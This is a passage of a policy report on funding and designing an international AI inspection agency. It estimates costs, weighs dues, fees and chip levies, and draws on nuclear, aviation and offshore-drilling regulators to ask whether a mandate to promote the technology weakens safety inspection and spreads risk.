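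Any AI office that the General Assembly created and paid for from the UN's regular budget would have to share in that budget's shortage. The United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget in September. In October, members still owed $1.46 billion, and a single country owed over 90% of it, according to *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The United States owed more than $4 billion in total, including peacekeeping. The UN Secretariat has cut 3,116 posts, and Guterres has proposed a slightly smaller budget of $3.3 billion for 2027. He cautioned that efficiency "alone cannot compensate for an unstable financial foundation" (*‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, Global Issues, 2026).

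A large contributor can slow an inspectorate down by paying late, without voting against any inspection. The main penalty is losing its vote, which happens only after about two years of arrears. Under the IAEA's assessment scale, the United States, its largest contributor, owes at least a quarter of the total, or about €110 million for 2026.

Governments seem more willing to pay for inspection than for the UN in general. In the 2025 fiscal year, the United States planned to pay everything it still owed the IAEA and the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, and nothing more to the UN's regular budget. But this preference gives inspectorates limited protection. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes funding restrictions on two leading non-proliferation agencies that the State Department regards as serving American security.

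### What a modest AI agency would cost

The estimate below is for an agency that tests the most capable models, visits the largest data centres and runs a small assistance programme. Every figure in the middle column is an assumption, chosen to be easy to change.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 150 people at a salary of €180,000 | €27.0 million |
| Their pensions, insurance and relocation | 30% of salary | €8.1 million |
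| Lawyers, translators, guards and administrators | 100 people at €100,000 each, all costs included | €10.0 million |
| Computing for model tests | 20 models, 200,000 chip-hours each, €3 per chip-hour | €12.0 million |
| Site visits | 100 visits at €50,000 each | €5.0 million |
| Offices, secure laboratory and networks | Lump sum | €15.0 million |
| **Inspection in all** | | **€77.1 million** |
| Promotion fund | Training, advisers and small grants, lump sum | €50.0 million |
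| **Whole agency** | | **€127.1 million** |

With a hundred visits a year, inspectors could see each of the ten largest data centres ten times, or each of the hundred largest once. Testing could cost less if developers let the agency run its tests on their machines, but the agency would then depend on them for access.

The budgets of two existing bodies suggest that the inspection figure is about right. The OPCW runs on roughly €80 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but does not inspect data centres, had about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. Inspection on this scale is cheap by the industry's standards. Belfield estimates that a single computing cluster of the GPT-5 generation costs $1 billion, which would pay for more than ten years of inspection.

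Promotion is cheap too, until the agency starts to supply computing power. At €3 an hour, one chip running all year costs €26,280.

| Chips supplied to members all year | Cost of the chips | Promotion in all | Inspection's share of the agency's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €50 million | 61% |
| 10,000 | €263 million | €313 million | 20% |
| 100,000 | €2.63 billion | €2.68 billion | 3% |

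Even the largest programme in the table would give each country little computing power. If 100 countries shared 10,000 chips equally, each would get 100, enough to run existing models for some public services but far too few to train a frontier model. The 100,000-chip programme would give each country 1,000 chips, and in total would equal one large private data centre.

The result does not depend much on the assumed prices. If computing cost half as much, the 10,000 chips would still cost about €131 million a year, more than the entire inspectorate. If the agency doubled its technical staff's pay, inspection would cost €112 million, less than half the cost of the chips at the original rate.

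Members of an agency with these proportions would find it hard to bargain as IAEA members do. If they insisted on spending equal amounts on the two tasks, a promotion budget of €77.1 million would rent fewer than 3,000 chips. If they chose 10,000 chips and wanted to spend as much on inspection, the inspectorate would have to quadruple, and there may not be enough qualified people to staff it. Members would probably have to give up on balance and protect the inspection budget separately, so that they could not cut site visits to make up for a shortage of chips.

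A government or company might offer computing time as a gift, which would keep the cost out of the agency's accounts. The donor would then control the benefit that was supposed to give members a reason to comply. If the donor disliked an inspection report, it could end the gift, and the countries that lost computing time would blame the inspectors.

### Hiring people who could work for a laboratory

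The assumed salary of €180,000 is high for an international organisation. The UN system bases its professional pay on that of the best-paid national civil service, which it takes to be the American federal service. An experienced specialist at the IAEA in Vienna takes home very roughly $110,000 to $130,000 a year, usually free of national income tax. In 2025 the leading American AI laboratories commonly advertised research engineering jobs at $300,000 a year or more before tax, plus shares. Many applicants would have to give up more than half their income to join an agency that paid on the ordinary UN scale.

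In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) observed that a few companies, mostly American, had most of the safety expertise. They concluded that a UN body should build consensus and norms rather than try to be a technical regulator.

Britain's institute has since shown that a public body can recruit better than feared. It advertised technical salaries of up to £145,000, well above normal civil-service pay but well below the laboratories', and hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people will evidently take a pay cut for interesting work with privileged access to models. But the institute belongs to one government, which can create a special pay scale on its own. An international agency would need its members to approve one, and many would be reluctant to pay a machine-learning engineer more than the diplomats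 who supervise the agency.

Existing agencies are moving to spend less. Staff costs make up 74% of the IAEA's regular operating budget. The EU supports aligning the agency's staff benefits with any changes across the UN system, but hopes the agency can still recruit and keep good people.

A cheaper alternative is secondment, in which governments or laboratories lend experts to the agency for a year or two and keep paying them. These experts would bring current knowledge, which goes out of date quickly in this field. But their future would depend on an employer with an interest in the findings, so the agency would have to keep them away from cases involving that employer or its rivals. With only five to ten companies to inspect, that might rule out most of their work. Paying its own staff properly would be worth the extra money. Doubling technical pay would add €35 million to the estimate,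 about the cost of renting 1,300 chips.

### Where the money could come from

States could pay for the agency themselves or make the industry pay. The choice affects who can put pressure on the agency, and whether it would lose money if AI development slowed.

| Source | Who gains leverage | Does income rise as AI grows? | Would the agency have a stake in expansion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State dues | The largest payers | Only if members vote for it | Little |
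| Voluntary donors | Whoever gives, project by project | Only if donors choose | Depends on the donor, and strong if AI companies give |
| Fees on developers | The few companies that pay | Yes, if the fee depends on activity | Weak for a flat fee, strong for a fee per model |
| Levy on chips or training runs | Governments that collect it, mainly chip exporters | Yes | Strong |

Dues give the agency the least stake in the industry's growth, but members can fall behind on them. If dues followed the IAEA's scale, the largest contributor would owe at least €19 million of the €77.1 million inspection budget. The United States shows no sign of joining, so other states would have to cover its share. They could afford to, but dues tend to stay flat while the work grows, as the IAEA's inspectors have found.

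Members can soften this by letting states choose how much to pay. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lets each government pick its class of contribution and also charges for its services. Its budget for 2026 and 2027 together is about 327 million Swiss francs. Letting governments choose makes membership easier to accept, but it also lets them pay less without falling into arrears.

There are good precedents for charging developers fees. The World Intellectual Property Organization earns more than nine-tenths of its income from fees, mostly for international patent applications, and is far less exposed to unpaid dues than the UN. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that possesses chemical weapons normally pays for the inspectors who watch it destroy them. The fees for frontier AI would be small. If ten companies shared the whole cost of inspection, each would pay €7.7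 million a year, less than 1% of the price of the $1 billion cluster. Belfield likewise expects compliance to cost only a small fraction of what developers spend on a model.

The basis of the fee matters more than its size. Belfield says each frontier developer does a large training run only once or twice a year. If the agency charged per run and ten runs a year funded it, advising governments to stop one would cost it a tenth of its inspection income. It might also hesitate to raise the threshold for scrutiny, because developers would stop paying for every model that fell below it. A flat annual charge on every company above a certain size would remove most of this incentive. National governments should collect the charge, so that a company could not threaten the agency directly by withholding payment.

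A levy on chips would raise the most. Nvidia alone sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2025, so a levy of 0.1% on those sales would have raised $115 million, more than inspection would cost. A levy of 1% would have raised over $1 billion, enough to fund a serious programme of computing power. France and several other countries set a precedent by helping to fund Unitaid, a global health agency, with a tax on airline tickets. But governments would have to collect the levy where companies make or sell chips, so the exporting countries, including the United States, home to the largest seller, could cut off the money.

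A chip levy would also give the agency the clearest stake in expansion. If chip sales doubled, so would its income, and if governments decided to slow the building of data centres, it would have to lay people off. But income that rises with chip sales would also help pay for inspections, since more chips and larger data centres mean more to inspect. To fund that work without rewarding the agency for each extra chip, members could first approve a budget based on the number of sites and models to be checked, then set each year's levy to raise that amount. Any surplus would go back to the payers.

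Dues or flat fees suit inspection best, because inspection costs a modest amount and is where independence matters most. Promotion can rely more on voluntary money, because a donor who steers a training programme does less harm than one who steers an investigation. The IAEA's main accounts follow this pattern, although it still has to seek €33.5 million from donors for safeguards work.

### The French fund and the appetite for promotion money

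France has tested whether anyone would pay to promote AI. In March 2024 its national AI commission proposed a €500 million international fund for AI in the public interest. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French government and its partners launched Current AI, a partnership to support open data, open-source tools and other public-interest projects. It began with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

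This was a respectable result for a voluntary appeal and close to the commission's figure, but it was small compared with the cost of computing. Spread over five years, $400 million is $80 million a year, which would rent roughly 3,000 chips at the rate assumed above and leave nothing for other expenses. Foundations and companies gave partly because they could choose which projects to support, through a body that did not have to satisfy nearly 200 governments. They might be less generous to an intergovernmental agency that spent their money according to a formula.

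UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a larger sum in New Delhi in February 2026. He called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to provide skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, and described the target as less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. That would be enough to rent 100,000 chips for about a year. Governments' unpaid dues to the UN suggest that raising this much from them every year would be hard. If the fund relied on voluntary pledges, countries using the chips would not know whether they would still have them the next year.

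Neither fund requires the countries it helps to accept inspectors. If the funds grow, they will compete with the promotion side of a dual-mandate agency by offering some of the same benefits on easier terms. Governments have been willing to pay for testing when they control it. Britain alone spends nearly as much on its institute as an entire international inspectorate is estimated to cost, so a group of twenty governments could easily afford the inspectors.

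## How promotion can weaken safety work inside one organisation

Even with enough funding, inspectors in an agency that also promotes AI would have to compete with the promotion staff for the director's attention, good recruits and the goodwill of member states. They would usually have fewer visible results than the promotion staff.

### Why effort drifts

Suppose the agency opens a computing centre that serves hospitals in twenty countries. Health ministers thank the director, journalists cover the opening, and the agency reports the number of patients helped. In the same year, its inspectors persuade a company to hold back a model until it has fixed a fault. Even if this prevented an accident, nobody can prove it, and members see only an angry company and a government complaining on its behalf.

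Promoting AI can weaken an agency's safety work even if nobody there is corrupt or careless about danger. A director who needs members' votes for the budget and for a second term will spend more time on the computing centre they want than on inspections. Ambitious staff may also prefer promotional work if it leads to senior posts. When money is short, inspections are easier to cut than training courses, because a country that loses a course it wanted will complain, but there may be no complaint if a tenth of the inspections are cancelled. After some years, even the inspectors may come to see a dispute that delays a project as a mistake.

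*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a formal account of how such a drift can arise. It begins with a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. Similarly, factory workers who are paid for each item they make may produce more at the expense of quality or of the machines.

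In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect measures of the results. With two tasks, promotion and safety, the worker's reward is

reward = *a* × measured promotion + *b* × measured safety + a fixed sum

The worker chooses the efforts that give the largest expected reward after subtracting the personal cost of making them. The employer chooses *a* and *b*, and would like both to be high enough to encourage hard work. But large random errors in a measure turn the reward into a lottery, and a worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay for accepting it. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the cost of that risk is

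½ × *r* × (*a*<sup>2</sup> × *V* + *b*<sup>2</sup> × *U*)

where *r* is the strength of the worker's dislike of risk, and *V* and *U* are the variances of the errors in measuring promotion and safety. When safety is very hard to measure, *U* is large and the employer has to keep *b* small. If *a* stays large, the worker moves effort from safety to promotion. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the employer should weaken the reward for the measurable task as well. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed salary with no reward for results.

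A small invented example shows how strong the effect can be. An agency has 100 staff, and the results of each task equal the square root of the number of people working on it, so four times as many people produce twice the results. Members give the director *a* units of credit for each promotion result and *b* for each safety result. The director gets the most credit by dividing the staff so that

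staff on promotion ÷ staff on safety = (*a* ÷ *b*)<sup>2</sup>

| Credit for a safety result, compared with a promotion result | Staff on promotion | Staff on safety | Promotion results | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Half | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| A quarter | 94 | 6 | 9.7 | 2.4 |

If members notice only half of what the safety staff achieve, the director moves 30 people from safety to promotion, leaving 20, and safety results fall by 37%. Members might not see much wrong, because total results fall by only 5%. But if a safety result is really worth twice as much as a promotion result, the agency should have put 80 people on safety. With only 20 there, it loses a fifth of the value it could have produced.

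Members could restore the even split by giving the director half as much credit for promotion. This appears to have no downside in the example because the total amount of work is fixed, but in practice people who get less credit may also do less work.

### Conflicting goals in government

Civil servants seldom get bonuses for results, so the theory needs some adapting. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies it to American federal agencies, which Congress can reward or punish through their budgets, powers and unpleasant public hearings. He predicts that an agency with conflicting goals will put too much effort into the goals that outsiders can easily measure and too little into the rest. This can happen even when officials share all of Congress's aims, because Congress cannot be sure that they do and so judges them by what it can measure.

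The prediction applies only where the goals conflict. Promotion and safety often help each other. A serious accident could ruin a young industry, and a hospital is more likely to adopt a model that experts have tested. The goals conflict when a safety check would delay a launch or stop a project, and those are the cases where a regulator's decision matters most.

Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber as well as protect wildlife and wild land. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly allowed logging in areas it had earlier protected. Parts of Congress encouraged this by asking for higher timber sales, but Biber argues that the service wasn't simply doing what Congress wanted, because Congress has often been dissatisfied enough to step in. In 1964, for example, it took over the power to designate wilderness. The members of an AI agency would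 find it harder to step in together, because those that mainly wanted computing power might be content to let safety work be neglected.

Regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a separate danger. It can start with gifts, the hope of a job, or reliance on companies for information. Single-purpose regulators can be captured too, but a dual mandate makes capture harder to recognise, because helping the industry, for example by speeding up a company's application, is part of the agency's official work.

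### Do mixed agencies perform worse?

The best statistical evidence comes from *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a study of 144 American federal agencies. It used the White House budget office's ratings, made during George W. Bush's presidency, of how well government programmes met their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 points out of 100, against 56.9 for the others. The gap was still about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for the agencies' budgets and political leanings. Mixing most other kinds of work, such as research and grants, made no significant difference, so the gap does not seem to come from doing several things at once.

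This supports the general worry about dual mandates, but not the claim that agencies neglect regulation in favour of promotion. Mixed agencies scored almost the same on regulation (49.0) as on their other work (48.2), whereas neglect should have made their regulation score lower. Part of Carrigan's explanation is that staff in mixed agencies are less sure of their priorities, which could harm both kinds of work.

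The equal scores do not rule out drift, however. The budget office could score only the results it could assess, and the theory predicts that mixed regulators will neglect the results that outsiders find hard to assess. For example, a regulator may meet its target for processing applications but miss a rare and catastrophic risk. The "other work" also included grants and services, not just the promotion of an industry. So the study is good evidence that mixed regulators perform worse, but it does little to explain why.

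It also does not follow that two agencies would do better than one. In the formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), competing missions cause harm, but one organisation can still be the better choice when the underlying tasks need close coordination. The cases of four well-known regulators, three of which governments broke up or replaced, provide more detail.

### The US Atomic Energy Commission

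Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) its dual mandate in 1954, two years before governments adopted the IAEA's Statute. The commission had both to encourage private companies to develop nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make weapons. Walker's official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (2000), describes these duties as in many respects both inseparable and incompatible.

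The AEC's leaders knew that an accident could set the industry back by years. They also feared that strict rules would drive away investors, and one commissioner warned in 1955 that unnecessary regulation might kill the industry before it got started. US officials thought they were competing with the Soviet Union to supply nuclear power to other countries. Congress's atomic energy committee pressed for faster results, and a bill that would have made the AEC build six reactors itself narrowly failed.

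The conflict became public in 1956, when a group of electricity companies asked to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts said it had too little information to be confident that the reactor could operate there "without public hazard". The AEC granted a construction permit anyway. It argued that the permit was conditional, and that the companies would need a further licence before they could run the reactor. But it is harder to refuse that licence after a company has paid to build the reactor. Part of the fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt.

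The AEC split the two jobs between two senior officials in 1961 and moved them to different locations in 1963, but critics were not satisfied. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says Congress created it after widespread criticism that the AEC's dual mandate was a conflict of interest. President Ford signed the law in October 1974, and the NRC and a separate research and development agency opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

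Walker blames the AEC's competing duties, and the priority it gave to weapons and promotion, for gradually destroying confidence in its safety work. Its mandate was therefore a major cause of its failure as a regulator, but the technology was also new, and even impartial experts could not settle some of the safety questions.

Separation did not solve the problem at first. Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. If a fault affected several plants, the NRC could class it as "generic" and license an individual plant without resolving it. One of the NRC's own commissioners thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing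 industry".

Congress had removed the conflict between promotion and safety by giving the NRC no duty to promote nuclear power, but it was still easier to count licences than prevented accidents. Staff had also brought their habits with them from the AEC.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), founded in 1958, had a duty to encourage air travel as well as to make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Critics accused the FAA of being too close to ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, and in October Congress rewrote the agency's mandate to make safety the highest priority.

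Congress acted ten months before the official investigation ended. In August 1997 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed a maintenance contractor that had wrongly packed oxygen generators as cargo, the airline that had failed to supervise the contractor, and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire-suppression equipment in that type of cargo hold. The board had recommended better fire protection after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA had judged that the benefits did not justify the cost.

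A regulator with no duty to promote air travel might have made the same calculation, since it would also have had to weigh costs against lives. The promotional mandate was at most one factor in the ValuJet crash, and probably a smaller one than the two companies' errors.

The reform was also less complete than is often assumed. The law as it stood in 2000, which Biber quotes, still required the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". In 2009, Biber still used the FAA as an example of an agency with conflicting goals.

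Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings triggered software that repeatedly pushed their noses down. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, which gave them a conflict of interest, and FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. Congress tightened supervision of these employees later that year. American air travel became much safer after 1996, but the new mandate did not reduce the FAA's dependence on Boeing, which understood the aircraft best.

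### The Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds, and regulated the safety of drilling. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history, which released about 4.9 million barrels.

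Within a month, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 each mission had a separate body. The national commission that investigated the disaster found the MMS's regulations inadequate, as the National Academies later noted. But according to Morrison's *Blame to go around*, the commission identified no sole cause and pointed to a series of errors by the companies.

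The MMS's revenue staff already worked mainly in Colorado, while most of its regulators were near the Gulf, particularly in Louisiana. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that this distance had reduced the conflict between the agency's goals, which is partly why Carrigan doubted that a further split would help. The agency's best-known scandal also involved revenue staff rather than rig inspectors. In 2008, investigators found that employees in a royalty-collection programme had accepted trips, parties and event tickets from the industry.

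The distance between the MMS's offices in Colorado and Louisiana eases concerns about revenue more than concerns about leasing, because its offshore division both leased the seabed for drilling and regulated the drilling. The conflict most similar to the one between promoting and safeguarding AI was therefore within a single division.

Politicians outside the agency made the conflict worse. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* counts 22 congressional hearings between 1982 and 1995 at which MMS staff testified and which dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Over the next 14 years there was one, and it was mostly about drilling on land. A 1995 law waived royalties on many new deep-water leases, although the technology to support deep-water drilling safely did not yet exist. Record lease sales followed. Presidents of both parties favoured more drilling, and by early 2010 polls showed that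 Americans put economic growth ahead of the environment by 15 percentage points.

Raising revenue also helped the agency survive after Congress almost abolished it in the mid-1990s, according to the Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's later book. This is close to the mechanism Biber describes, with lease sales and revenue as the results Congress could see. But a separate safety regulator would have faced the same uninterested Congress, so the combined mandate was one factor among several.

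Carrigan found that the break-up changed little about how the staff worked together. Politicians' attention also faded quickly. Hearings on regulation jumped to 13 in 2010, then fell to seven in 2011 and three in 2012. Politicians could reorganise the agency at once and in public, but they would have had to stay interested in drilling safety for years.

### Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency

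Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated reactors but was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of them melted down.

An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that people as well as nature had caused the Fukushima disaster. It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut all power at the site, and that neither had made sure the plant was ready. The commission described the relationship as regulatory capture. TEPCO knew more than its regulators and had used that advantage to press them to delay or soften new rules.

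NISA's place in the ministry caused its failure more directly than the mandates of the FAA and the MMS caused theirs, because officials could move between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, and their superiors wanted the reactors to keep running. But the commission's findings about expertise suggest that moving NISA out of the ministry would not have been enough, because even an independent regulator is in a weak position if it has to ask the company whether a risk is serious.

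In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new regulator required reactors to meet stricter standards before restarting, and in November 2024 it formally refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant. That refusal is evidence that it is independent in practice. Separating regulation from promotion probably helped, although the Fukushima accident also made it much easier for a Japanese regulator to refuse.

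### Does promotion bias the IAEA?

Critics say the IAEA has the same defect. In March 2024 the agency and the Belgian government hosted a summit in Brussels to encourage the use of nuclear energy, three months after 22 countries had pledged to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. Linda Pentz Gunter, who directs the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, called this aggressive marketing in CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power*. She also argued that spreading civilian technology helps countries make bombs, but that is a separate question from whether promotion makes the inspectors less strict.

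Her most telling example is the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, who warned the UN Security Council in 2022 that fighting near Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station could lead to a catastrophe. He has also said of the war there, "The problem is not nuclear energy". Gunter replies that wind farms would pose no such danger. Grossi may well be right that the war is to blame, but he leads an organisation with a duty to expand nuclear power, so listeners cannot easily tell whether he is judging safety or defending the technology. The AEC lost public trust in much the same way.

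The charge that the IAEA markets nuclear power is fair, since promotion is in its Statute. There is much less evidence that promotion has corrupted its inspections. The inspectors work in a separate safeguards department with its own deputy director general, although all departments answer to Director General Grossi. Their worst known failure, in Iraq, happened because they looked only at declared sites, not because they wanted to protect nuclear sales. The agency has also repeatedly reported states to the Security Council, even though doing so does not help it promote nuclear power.

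Hibbs, who defends the agency, stresses that treaties oblige it to apply safeguards. This gives its staff considerable autonomy in applying them and has made governments more willing to fund them. Between 1970 and 1994 the annual safeguards budget grew roughly eighty-fold, from $1.2 million to about $100 million, while the Technical Cooperation Fund grew about tenfold, from about $5 million to about $50 million, so promotion did not crowd out inspection. But much of the growth in safeguards spending came from the NPT, which gave the agency many more places to inspect. An AI agency without a similar treaty could not count on the same protection.

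Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that much of their work is measurable, which the theory would predict to be important. They can weigh nuclear material and compare the result with a state's accounts. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so members can judge whether its inspectors would notice a loss of that size. Safeguards can therefore withstand pressure from promotion better than most safety work can.

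The IAEA's defence on reactor safety is that it does not license reactors. National regulators decide whether a plant may operate, so the agency never faces the choice that the AEC faced on Lake Erie. Its staff have also wanted more safety powers than its members would give them. After Fukushima, staff proposed that states commit to hosting safety reviews, and the opposition that defeated the idea came from powerful member governments rather than from pro-industry staff.

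Hibbs also describes a seminar that the agency held in 2006 for countries interested in nuclear power. The leader of an East African delegation arrived hoping to have a first power station in ten years and left thinking it would take thirty. One anecdote cannot show how the agency usually behaves, but an agency interested only in promoting nuclear power would be unlikely to give that advice.

### What an AI agency would share

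Belfield's agency would be more exposed to these pressures than the IAEA, because deciding which countries qualify for advanced chips would resemble licensing. A state's reactors can keep running after the IAEA finds it in breach, but by refusing a country chips, the AI agency would immediately stop data centres and research projects that the agency's own promotion staff might have spent years planning.

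The results of its safety work would also be harder to measure, since neither chip counts nor clean test results can show that a model is safe. Members might instead ask how many models were tested or sites visited. Those counts would make inspection more visible but reward quick tests over slow ones. The NRC's attention to licences similarly distracted it from problems that affected many plants. Counting reported incidents would be misleading in another way, because the number rises when companies report more honestly.

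The agency would depend on the same companies for both promotion and safeguards. The IAEA's promotion staff can buy radiotherapy machines from firms that its inspectors have no reason to investigate. In frontier AI, the five to ten companies that Belfield expects the agency to monitor would also own many of the best models it could offer to poorer countries. If hospitals in forty countries used one company's model through the agency's programme, an inspector who found a dangerous fault in it would be asking colleagues to withdraw a service that patients relied on. That could make the inspector reluctant to act, even without any threat from the company.

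Capture could also make the agency stricter in ways that favour the leading companies. Large developers might welcome expensive tests that smaller rivals could not afford. Staff trained at large developers might sincerely regard their old employers' methods as the proper standard and fail a safer but unfamiliar approach. Members would have to watch for rules that protected the leading companies as well as rules that were too weak.

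International membership offers some protection. The AEC, the FAA, the MMS and NISA all answered to governments that wanted their own industries to grow, whereas most members of an AI agency would have no frontier company to protect. They would share the damage if a model failed, and could support inspectors against the company's home government. But promotion also matters most to these countries. If they feared losing computing time in a dispute, they might prefer the inspectors to keep quiet.

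A lack of expertise would be the hardest of these problems to solve. MMS officials turned to the industry for help in the 1990s because deep-water drilling was new to them, and one later praised the "tremendous value" of the collaboration. Such help can be valuable, since regulators can't write sensible rules for a technology they don't understand. Frontier AI changes faster than oil rigs or aircraft, and a few companies employ many of the people who understand it best. An agency short of experts would be tempted to let developers test their own models on its behalf, as the FAA let Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft. It would then need enough specialists of its own to notice when the developers were wrong, and managers willing to back those specialists when a company objected.

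## Whether sharing the technology spreads the danger

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a reactor it had received as peaceful aid. Canada had agreed in 1956 to supply the reactor, called CIRUS, for research. The United States had supplied its heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and argued that it had kept its word. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but CIRUS kept running until 2010.

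This happened because the suppliers had handed over dual-use technology and could not get it back. It could have happened even with independent regulators and well-funded inspectors, so an honest and careful AI agency could make the same mistake.

Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control specialist, said of the Indian bomb, "We basically gave it to them." Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, quotes him as typical of a growing number of critics. That overstates the case, because India had able physicists of its own and a strong motive after its rival China tested a bomb in 1964. Henry Sokolski, whom Hymans also quotes, more cautiously thinks nuclear weapons would have spread even without Eisenhower's programme, but much later and far less widely. Testing that claim requires comparing many countries.

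### What the nuclear statistics show

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help under these agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that suppliers regarded as harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann argues that a country with trained staff and working reactors can build a bomb sooner and more cheaply, so its leaders are more tempted to try when a crisis comes.

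Some of the IAEA's own aid has also been linked to the pursuit of weapons. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the agency's technical cooperation, the most widely available kind of nuclear assistance, which earlier research had ignored. They found that states were more likely to seek weapons if the agency had helped them with the fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to making fuel and processing it after use). This is the most direct evidence about a dual mandate, because the same organisation gave the aid and inspected the recipients. It is not evidence against the agency's work on cancer or crops, which makes up far more of the programme.

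Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that a narrower group of transfers, which he calls sensitive assistance, was an important cause of the spread of nuclear weapons. These transfers include bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. According to Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, France gave Israel this kind of help from 1959 to 1965. Israel is thought to have built its first weapon by 1967.

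Kroenig and three other scholars replied to Fuhrmann in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). If Kroenig is right that only sensitive assistance matters, suppliers can safely train physicists and sell ordinary reactors as long as they withhold the plants that make bomb material. Fuhrmann, however, concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". A third researcher, Philipp Bleek, got results that supported neither of them. According to Hymans, in some of Bleek's models civilian help was associated with a *lower* chance of getting the bomb, which Bleek found so implausible that he suspected a missing variable.

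Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to later seek nuclear weapons. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had power reactors and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. The number of programmes in the table is calculated from the percentages he reports.

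| Power reactors in the country | Country-years observed | Weapons programmes started | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The last two rows show a rate two and a half times as high in countries that had or were building a reactor. This seems to support the critics, but the difference depends on four cases. One is Iran, where work on the power station had stopped when the weapons programme began. If Iran is left out for that reason, the result is no longer close to statistical significance.

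Industrial countries are also more likely to be able to build power stations and bombs. After Miller adjusted for industry and income, a nuclear energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by about 40%, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven. Energy programmes also made little difference to whether countries that sought a bomb got one. Four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. If North Korea counts as having an energy programme, which is debatable, the figures become five of ten and two of seven.

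Fifteen weapons programmes are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. They also leave out research reactors such as CIRUS. His study is good evidence that power stations do not usually lead to bombs, but it provides little evidence about the kind of help India received. Fuhrmann's data have a different weakness, because they count agreements, which may never lead to any real help. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in the data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor.

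### Countries that want weapons may ask for help

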